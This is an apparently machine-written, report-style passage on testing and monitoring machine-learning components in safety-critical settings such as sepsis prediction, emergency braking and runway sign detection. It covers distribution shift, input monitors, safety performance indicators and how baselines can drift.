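The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also did not reliably predict its accuracy on altered ones, since the 95 percent confidence intervals for all the correlations between the two included zero.

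However, the choice of seed mattered much less than the alteration. Pixelation reduced average accuracy by 56 points, and nearly all copies would be within about 5 points of the new average. In this experiment, all the copies lost accuracy, and underspecification made the size of the loss somewhat uncertain. The breast tissue results varied much more, though those models also differed in design.

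D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medical models. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a camera type missing from the training data. The versions varied more on this camera type than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two versions had similar calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

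D'Amour and colleagues' results for skin conditions are weaker, and they describe this analysis as exploratory. Ten versions of a classifier varied in accuracy on different skin types, but sampling noise could easily explain the variation for three of the four types tested. For the fourth, p was 0.03, which is not strong evidence after four comparisons.

Training a model again with the same seed may not reproduce it exactly. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a repeated training run for a network that outlines polyps. The two runs' Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1, differed by 0.004 on validation images and by up to 0.013 on images from elsewhere. The seed did not control the random alteration of training images, and the software was not required to repeat its calculations exactly. A single repeat gives little evidence of how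 large such differences usually are.

Variation between runs also weakens claims that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86 percent of medical image classification papers had more than a 5 percent probability of falsely claiming that one model was better. That estimate did not include variation between seeds. The paper adds this variation in a simulation and finds that researchers need stronger evidence to support their claims. It describes the work as preliminary.

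A baseline for changed conditions applies only to the trained model it was measured on. A team that retrains a sign detector has to repeat its tests in fog, in low sun and with other cameras, even if the data, settings and test score are the same as before.

### Clinical models at other hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and routines, so a model moved from one hospital to another can face several changes at once. *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) describes a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. It performed well on data from the hospital where it was trained but significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

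*Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) discusses a commercial product that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from electronic health records. Its developers used data from three health systems. Later studies elsewhere produced mixed results on its accuracy and usefulness. Hellmeier and colleagues think the studies' designs explain some of the differences, but still see substantial variation between hospitals.

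The product's performance also changed over time. When COVID-19 arrived, at least one large academic hospital had to switch it off, and the number of alerts per patient rose substantially in a sample of 24 hospitals. Many patients now had a disease that was absent from the development data.

Hospitals could adjust the score at which the product raised an alert, but at the time of these studies they had little opportunity to retrain it on their own patients. Lowering the threshold catches more cases of sepsis but causes more false alarms. Changing the threshold doesn't help the model distinguish patients with sepsis from others with similar scores.

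### Predicting performance at a second hospital

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, tried to estimate such a loss before a model is used in a new setting. They studied a different sepsis model, trained on data from one hospital's emergency department. The data covered 278,947 patient visits, and 2.1 percent of the patients had sepsis.

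Doctors at Hospital A ordered a particular laboratory test for 11 percent of patients. At Hospital B, which had similar patients, they ordered it for 23 percent. The difference matters because the model can treat an order as evidence of illness, and an order is stronger evidence when doctors test mainly patients they suspect have sepsis than when they test more widely.

The method searches Hospital A's data for a group of patients on which the model does as badly as possible. It allows the pattern of test orders to change but keeps the mix of ages, other demographic characteristics and sepsis diagnoses the same. Mathematically, the worst-case risk is:

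R = max E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α), subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α

W indicates whether a doctor ordered the test, and Z stands for the characteristics that must stay the same. μ is the expected loss for patients with given values of W and Z. When the metric is accuracy, μ is their error rate. The function h selects patients and must keep a share of 1 − α.

Suppose Hospital A has 100 patients of similar age without sepsis. Ten have had the test, and the model is wrong for 20 percent of them. It is wrong for 5 percent of the other 90, so the overall error rate is 6.5 percent. If the method must keep 40 patients, it keeps all ten who were tested and 30 who were not. This raises the share tested from 10 to 25 percent and the error rate from 6.5 to 8.75 percent. The method does the same for every other combination of characteristics, so it cannot produce a bad result just by choosing older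 or sicker patients.

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 patients from Hospital A whose data had not been used in training. When it kept the worst 39 percent of them, 23 percent of that group had been tested, the same share as at Hospital B. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A. Its accuracy at Hospital B was roughly equal to the worst-case estimate for this group and well within the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval.

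This result is encouraging because the estimate required only Hospital B's testing rate, not its patients' diagnoses. But it is a single comparison. The worst case is also meant to be a lower limit, so performance could be noticeably better at another hospital with the same testing rate. The method also cannot cover events that are missing from the original data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

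In the same study, doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly. But accuracy is a weak measure for a disease as rare as sepsis, because a model that never predicted it would be right for 97.9 percent of patients. In a group of 10,000 patients, about 210 would have sepsis, and a fall of one percentage point in accuracy would mean 100 more wrong answers. These could be 100 more false alarms or 100 more missed cases, which would be nearly half of all the sepsis cases. A safety analyst would therefore need separate rates for false alarms and missed cases.

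### When people respond to the component

A test on stored records cannot show how people will behave once they have the component's output. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks were a useful cue in the stored images because a doctor had already judged the lesion suspicious. Doctors who use the classifier to help make that judgement may not have drawn the marks yet.

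The commercial sepsis product seems to have had a similar weakness. According to Hellmeier and colleagues, it apparently used orders for antimicrobial drugs as an input. Such an order suggests that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a later alert is unlikely to help much, but it would still count as a correct prediction in a test on past records. If doctors began waiting for the alert before ordering the drugs, the model would also lose that input.

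A successful component can make its own results look worse. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the 40 cases, so 20 patients develop sepsis. The share of correct alerts appears to fall from 40 to 20 percent, although the model's predictions have not changed and patients are better off.

The response to a component's output can also make the component look better than it is. Saria and Subbaswamy give predictive policing as an example of a dangerous feedback loop. If software predicts crime in one district, police may patrol there more and record more offences. These records would seem to confirm the prediction and could then enter the data for the next version.

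A system can become less safe even if a component's error rate stays the same. Suppose the runway sign detector misses 2 signs in 10,000, and pilots, who also watch for signs, independently overlook 1 in 100. Together they then miss 2 signs in a million. If pilots come to rely on the alert and overlook 1 sign in 10 when it stays silent, 2 signs in 100,000 will be missed by both, a tenfold increase in risk.

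To anticipate such effects, a team has to study people using the component under realistic conditions. Some effects may not appear in a short trial, because users need time to learn how far they can rely on the component.

### Where performance carried over

Test results have also carried over well in some cases. The accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 classifier that Recht and colleagues tested fell only from 98.4 to 95.5 percent on their new images, while that of an older method fell from 85.6 to 73.1 percent. The sepsis model that Subbaswamy and colleagues studied lost little accuracy under many testing patterns. It was also significantly more accurate than a simple, commonly used warning score, even on patient groups chosen to make the model perform badly.

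In the sepsis study, the development data already included the kinds of case that became more common. Hospital A had patients with and without sepsis, some tested and some not, and the method changed only how often each combination occurred. The retinal networks fit the same pattern, since the two that differed in calibration on the unfamiliar camera had agreed on the four familiar ones. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the new images came from the same larger collection as the old ones, on which it had made few errors.

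Engineers can try to create this variety deliberately. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes further training for two models that answer questions about images. The training examples contained misleading cues, and the test used other types of cue. As the variety in training increased, both models became more accurate on the unseen types. This is better evidence of transfer than a test on more examples of the same cues would have been.

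Both models also became less accurate on ordinary images. If one image in 100 contains a misleading cue, a loss of about 0.2 percentage points on the ordinary images cancels out a gain of 20 points on the misleading ones. The change could still be worthwhile if errors on the misleading images were much more dangerous, but the team would need to measure accuracy on both groups again and record a new baseline for each.

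## Checking a deployed component against its baseline

Engineers can use a baseline to detect a decline in a deployed component's performance only if they keep comparing new results with it. Suppose a pedestrian detector missed 2 percent of pedestrians in its release tests, and the manufacturer wants to know whether it still misses about the same percentage on the road.

### Comparing miss counts

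The engineers first choose a quantity that they measured before release and can measure again, in this case the share of pedestrians missed, ideally measured separately for each kind of weather. They then decide how much operational data to collect for each comparison. Among 10,000 pedestrians, a detector that performs as it did in testing would miss 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 14 if misses are independent.

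The engineers compare the observed number of misses with an alarm limit. A limit of 242 misses, three standard deviations above the expected 200, would cause a false alarm in fewer than 2 of 1,000 such windows. If the true miss rate rises to 3 percent, the detector will miss about 300 pedestrians, and an alarm is almost certain.

A smaller window gives an earlier but less reliable result. With 500 pedestrians, the expected number of misses is 10, and a limit of three standard deviations puts the alarm at 20 misses. A detector that misses 3 percent of pedestrians would reach that limit in only about 12 percent of windows. The right window size depends on how long the manufacturer could tolerate an undetected decline.

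The team should also decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. A monthly count might lead to an investigation, while a check on every image could return control to the driver within a second.

### Missing and late answers

Miss counts are hard to obtain because a detector leaves no record of the people it missed. Someone has to find them in recordings, or another sensor has to detect them. Even when the correct answer does become available, it can come late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts loan defaults, which may happen only months after the lending decision.

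Runway signs are an easier case because they stay in one place. After a flight, an airline could compare the aircraft's recorded position with a chart of the airport's signs and count the signs the component missed. This would help monitor the fleet but would come too late to warn the crew on that flight.

Engineers therefore also use checks that do not need the correct answer. Some measure whether the inputs resemble the development data, and others are meant to estimate the error rate.

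### Conformal anomaly detection

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) monitored the camera images of a simulated emergency braking system. A neural network used these images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and a controller applied the brakes.

Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It usually rebuilds images well if they resemble its training images, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image, called the reconstruction error, suggests an input unlike the training data. They trained the autoencoder on the same 8,160 images as the distance network and recorded its reconstruction errors on 2,040 further images, which serve the same purpose as the calibration set in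 conformal prediction.

Each new image gets a p-value:

p = (number of calibration images with an error of at least α) / 2,040

Here α is the new image's reconstruction error. If 15 calibration images have an error at least that large, p is 0.007, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.01 raises an alarm. An image from the same distribution as the calibration images has about a 1 percent chance of triggering an alarm. This holds even if the autoencoder is poor, although a poor autoencoder may fail to detect unfamiliar images.

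### Six false alarms a minute

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is too high for a monitor that judges each image separately. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 600 a minute, so the monitor would raise about six false alarms a minute in ordinary conditions. Drivers would soon ignore it or turn it off.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by combining evidence over time. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only if at least three of the ten images in a second have p-values below 0.01. If the images were independent, false alarms would fall from 360 an hour to about one every two and a half hours. The actual improvement would be smaller because real images are not independent. An unusual lorry, for example, can stay in view for many seconds.

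A more flexible method also uses the size of each p-value. In a simple version, the monitor multiplies a running score by 0.5/√p for each p-value. For familiar inputs, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this factor then averages 1. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. One p-value of 0.01 followed by three of 0.5 gives a score of only 1.8, but six of 0.01 in a row give more than 15,000.

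Cai and Koutsoukos average over many versions of this formula. For each camera image, their autoencoder produces several slightly different reconstructions, and they combine the resulting p-values into one score, M. They then keep a running total over successive images:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log M_(t−1) − δ)

The deduction δ brings the total back towards zero in ordinary driving, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit τ. In one setting, δ was 6 and τ was 156. If log M stays at 20, the total grows by 14 with each image and passes the limit after twelve images, which takes 0.6 seconds at the camera's rate of 20 images a second.

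The detector treats the p-values of the different reconstructions as independent, which is doubtful because they all come from the same camera image. If that image is unusual but harmless, the p-values will probably all be small. In one episode, the autoencoder could not accurately rebuild a speed-limit sign, and the p-values fell until the car had passed it. The running total can absorb a brief novelty like this without an alarm, but a harmless one that stays in view could still cause one.

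### Braking in simulated rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the monitor in 200 braking episodes. The distance network's training images had light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. The rain stayed within that range in 108 episodes and exceeded it in 92. With each of six settings, the autoencoder monitor raised zero to two false alarms and detected all 92 episodes with heavier rain. The average delay was 18 to 20 images, or just under a second.

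Such warnings could be valuable. The distance network's average error in its original tests was 0.56 metres, but in one episode with heavier rain it reached almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped vehicle. The simulated rain changed only the images, not the road's grip. But a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 25 metres during the monitor's delay, so some alarms could come too late to prevent a collision.

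The evidence on false alarms is limited. One of the 108 ordinary episodes lasted about seven seconds. If the others were about as long, the whole set covers less than 13 minutes of driving. Even no false alarms in that time would be statistically compatible with a true rate of one every four or five minutes.

The monitor also had to keep up with the camera, which took an image every 50 milliseconds. Processing ten reconstructions took about 37 milliseconds and twenty took about 75, so the settings with twenty would have been too slow on the computer used. A different network, which measures how far an image lies from the centre of the training data, took about 2 milliseconds and had similar results.

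In a second experiment, painted lines on the road misled a self-driving controller. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 episodes with such lines, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. The monitor correctly recognised the images as unfamiliar, but its alarms did not show which episodes would end in a crash.

Real images seem to be harder. In Koutsoukos's slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a related monitor was trained on 23,403 airport images of aircraft and ground vehicles, with people as the unfamiliar class. The area under its ROC curve was about 0.85, so it would score a random image of a person as more unusual than a random image from the familiar classes about 85 percent of the time.

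### Detectable shifts that do no harm

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to detect a change in a whole batch of inputs. They altered images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, for example by rotating them, adding noise or removing some of one category. They then applied statistical tests for a difference between the altered images and the originals.

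The best method overall compared the probabilities that an existing classifier gave to each category, rather than the images themselves, using a separate test for each category and a correction for running several tests. Across all the simulated shifts, it detected 19 percent from 10 images, 47 percent from 100, and 79 percent from 10,000. Large shifts were much easier to detect than small ones.

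Some of the detected changes were harmless. In one data set, the development images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. The tests even found a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

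With enough images, a statistical test can detect differences too small to affect the component, so a highly significant result does not mean that the component has a serious problem. To tell whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the new images that look least like the development data, then checking the classifier's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking every image, but it cannot be done in a moving car.

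### Estimating errors without labels

The simplest estimate of a component's error rate uses the component's own confidence. If its answers have an average confidence of 0.94 and it is well calibrated, about 6 percent of them should be wrong. But calibration often fails when conditions change, which is when engineers most need the estimate.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that measures disagreement between versions of the same model. The method replaces fixed values in the network's last layer with probability distributions, then samples from them to produce many slightly different versions. Before deployment, engineers run these versions on batches of familiar inputs and record, for each batch, the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. During deployment, the method raises an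 alarm if this rate is higher than, say, 90 percent of the recorded rates.

The method was tested on three changes known to reduce accuracy. The table gives the share of harmful shifts the method detected, averaged over ten training runs.

| New data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
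| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results for heart patients varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. This setting also allows one in ten ordinary batches to trigger an alarm, which is too many for continuous use. At 10 images a second, batches of 50 would produce more than one false alarm a minute.

The method's main advantage is that it can ignore some harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to later records. Accuracy barely changed, and the method raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, accuracy fell and the method usually detected the problem.

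A few true labels can make such estimates more trustworthy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a model's predictions in place of missing labels and corrects the resulting bias with a small labelled sample. Suppose the estimated error rate of a detector, based on predicted labels, is 4 percent on a large batch. On the labelled sample, the same method gives an estimate of 3.5 percent, but the true rate is 5.5 percent. Adding the 2-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 6 percent for the large batch. The correction is reliable only if the labelled sample is large enough and chosen without bias.

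### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

Engineers can also take old, labelled data, apply the changes they have observed in service, and measure the model's errors on the altered data. To do this correctly, they need to know what caused the change. For example, more rain and a dirty lens may blur the images in similar ways, but they call for different corrections.

Leest and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening time falls, people may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a database fault may have replaced some listening records with zeros while people listen as much as before.

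Two existing methods each assume one of these causes. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of users has changed, so it gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the recorded values have changed, so it pairs new records with old ones and reuses the old labels. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

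| Actual change | Assuming no effect | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records are lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but was worse than assuming no effect when the assumption was false. When both changes occurred, the old F1 score was a better guide than either method.

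Leest and colleagues therefore separate the two kinds of change. They use system logs to identify faults, such as a failed link to the user database, and reproduce them at the same rate in the labelled data. They then reweight the records using only variables that the faults did not affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and compare its answers with the known labels.

The experiments used simulated faults in 15 real data sets. With missing values on twelve benchmark data sets, the method's estimate of the F1 score had an average error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for assuming the faults had no effect and 4.0 for importance weighting. On the streaming data, the figures were 6.8, 11.2 and 9.9. On loan data, the method was slightly less accurate than assuming no effect. The conditions were also favourable, because the method was given information about which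 faults had occurred.

A simulated twelve-week deployment of the streaming model showed that the size of a shift is a poor measure of its harm. In week 6, a database fault affected a substantial share of users, but repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. In week 12, repairing outdated listening records would even have lowered the F1 score. The method's estimate also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left almost doubled. The true labels took 37 days to arrive, so a team relying on the estimate would have kept using a badly degraded model for over a month.

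All these experiments used tabular data, not images. Engineers could try something similar with a runway sign detector by recording how dirty the lens is, adding equivalent dirt to labelled test images, and reweighting the images for the current weather. They would first have to show that the artificial dirt affects the detector as real dirt does.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, a component processes real inputs but does not control the system. A new pedestrian detector might run in customers' cars while the old one still operates the brakes. Engineers can then collect evidence under real conditions without exposing anyone to the new detector's mistakes. Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS for this kind of data.

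Running two versions on the same images also reduces the number of labels needed. When two versions of a yes-or-no detector agree on an image, both are right or both are wrong, so the difference between their error rates depends only on the images where they disagree. If they disagree on 120 of 100,000 images, people need to label only those 120 to find out which version makes fewer errors. The comparison does not give either version's total error rate, because it misses the errors that both versions make.

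Shadow operation also cannot show what happens after the component acts. If the new detector would have braked earlier, the later images would have been different. The driver would also behave differently if they came to rely on the new system.

### Safety performance indicators

Field results can affect a safety case only if engineers connect them to its claims. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, makes this connection with safety performance indicators. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) explains that each indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold and belongs to a specific claim. If the measurement violates the threshold, the claim is false as stated.

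For the runway sign detector, the claim might be that it misses at most 2 signs in 10,000, and the indicator would be the miss rate the airline calculates from charts and flight records. A performance measure such as average processing time would be a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depended on it.

Lagging indicators measure failures, such as accidents or driver interventions, after they happen. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, usually provide data faster and may give an earlier warning, but their link to harm is less certain. Herd and Heinemann recommend attaching the two kinds to separate claims, partly so that the safety case does not count the same evidence twice.

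### Updating confidence in a safety argument

Herd and Heinemann also propose a way to update confidence in a claim automatically. Their example detector for traffic cones at road construction sites found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests, a recall of 95.7 percent. They express this result in subjective logic, the calculus of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that CUBICS uses, and add some uncertainty because the test data may be flawed.

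During operation, a monitor examines ten images at a time. An image violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If one of the ten images violates the indicator, the belief that it holds is 0.75, the disbelief is 0.08 and the uncertainty is 0.17.

Adding these nine successes and one failure to the test record would lower the estimated recall only from 95.62 to 95.60 percent. Herd and Heinemann want a faster response to violations, so after combining the old and new evidence, their rule moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief. Moving 8 percent of a belief of 0.90, for example, would lower it to about 0.83. They acknowledge that this departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. The resulting belief is therefore better suited to triggering a review than to estimating the detector's recall.

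They tested the rule in a driving simulator. In one scenario, the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim fell at once and then recovered slowly. By the end, both belief and uncertainty were lower than at the start. In a scenario without violations, belief gradually increased. The rule thus behaved as they intended, but they did not test whether the updated confidence predicts how the detector will perform later.

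The indicator also has two weaknesses. A detector that misses four of the ten cones in every image never violates it, so confidence in a recall of 95.7 percent would grow while the true recall was 60 percent. Images without cones also count as successes, so a long drive on an ordinary motorway would increase confidence in cone detection. Engineers could avoid both problems by counting individual cones and ignoring images that contain none. A harder problem is that the simulator supplied the true positions of the cones, which a real car would not have.

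### After an alarm

When a monitor that checks every image raises an alarm, the system may need to fall back immediately. Cai and Koutsoukos suggest switching to a different controller or to human supervision. For the runway alert, the system could tell the crew that sign detection is unavailable, so that they do not take the absence of an alert to mean that the taxiway is clear. The fallback also needs testing in the conditions that trigger the alarm, because a driver who suddenly has to take over in thick fog, for example, may do no better than the component.

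For slower indicators, Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists for a set time or number of observations, which prevents switching back and forth. Such a delay would be dangerous if a collision were imminent.

If a component performs badly only in certain conditions, the operator can restrict its use to other conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use simulation results to learn such limits for their self-parking car, as rules about lighting, fog, rain and speed. People need to check the learned rules before using them. Two of the published rules contradict each other for a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour in light rain.

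Retraining can take weeks, and it is the wrong response to some problems. A dirty lens needs cleaning, and Leest and colleagues would repair a faulty database before retraining the model that uses it. D'Amour and colleagues found that versions with similar test scores can differ under other conditions. A record of 15,000 approaches without a missed sign is therefore evidence only for the version that made them, and a retrained component needs its own baseline.

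The team must also recheck the monitors after retraining the component. The disagreement figures in Nguyen and colleagues' method apply to only one trained model, and an autoencoder must be trained on the new data to recognise inputs that are now familiar.

### Changing the baseline

Leest and colleagues compare new data either with held-out test data or with data from an earlier period of acceptable performance. Data from an earlier period is convenient because it reflects real use. But if the team keeps replacing that period with a more recent one, a gradual decline in performance can go unnoticed.

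Suppose a pedestrian detector finds 99.5 percent of pedestrians at release, and a deteriorating lens lowers this rate by 0.2 percentage points every month. The team compares each month's rate with the previous month's and investigates any fall of more than 0.5 points.

| Month | Recall | Change from the previous month | Change from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.9% | −0.2 points | −0.6 points |
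| 8 | 97.9% | −0.2 points | −1.6 points |
| 12 | 97.1% | −0.2 points | −2.4 points |

After a year the detector misses almost six times as many people as at release, but the monthly comparison never raises an alarm because each month's result is "expected" given the month before. Comparison with the release baseline would have raised an alarm in month 3.

A fixed safety limit prevents the team from accepting unlimited decline in this way. If the detector must find at least 98 percent of pedestrians, it fails in month 8, whatever the latest baseline is. The limit has to be based on the possible harm, as Pai's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 is, and not on the detector's past results. The team may change it only if the hazard analysis changes, for instance because the car now has a second sensor that catches some of the misses.

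The team still needs the release baseline, because a fall to 98.1 percent would stay within the safety limit. It can use the baseline to decide when to investigate and the limit to decide when to stop using the component.

Engineers can legitimately change the baseline in some cases. If a car moves to a foggy coast, they can recalculate its expected overall recall from the new share of fog. They can also add a condition once they have tested it with labelled data. But if recall in clear weather has fallen, they should find the cause and show that the lower figure still meets the safety limit before recording it as a new baseline. Smith and colleagues' definition supports this caution because it bases expected performance on validation and calibration, so poor performance does not become expected just because it occurs in the field.

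The same problem can affect input monitors. Suppose engineers add 500 foggy images from the road to the 2,040 calibration images of an autoencoder that has never seen fog. Before the change, a new foggy image might have had a p-value near zero. Afterwards, about half of the foggy calibration images would have errors at least as large as the new image's, which gives a p-value of about 0.1. The monitor would stop raising alarms in fog, even if nobody had tested the detector in those conditions.
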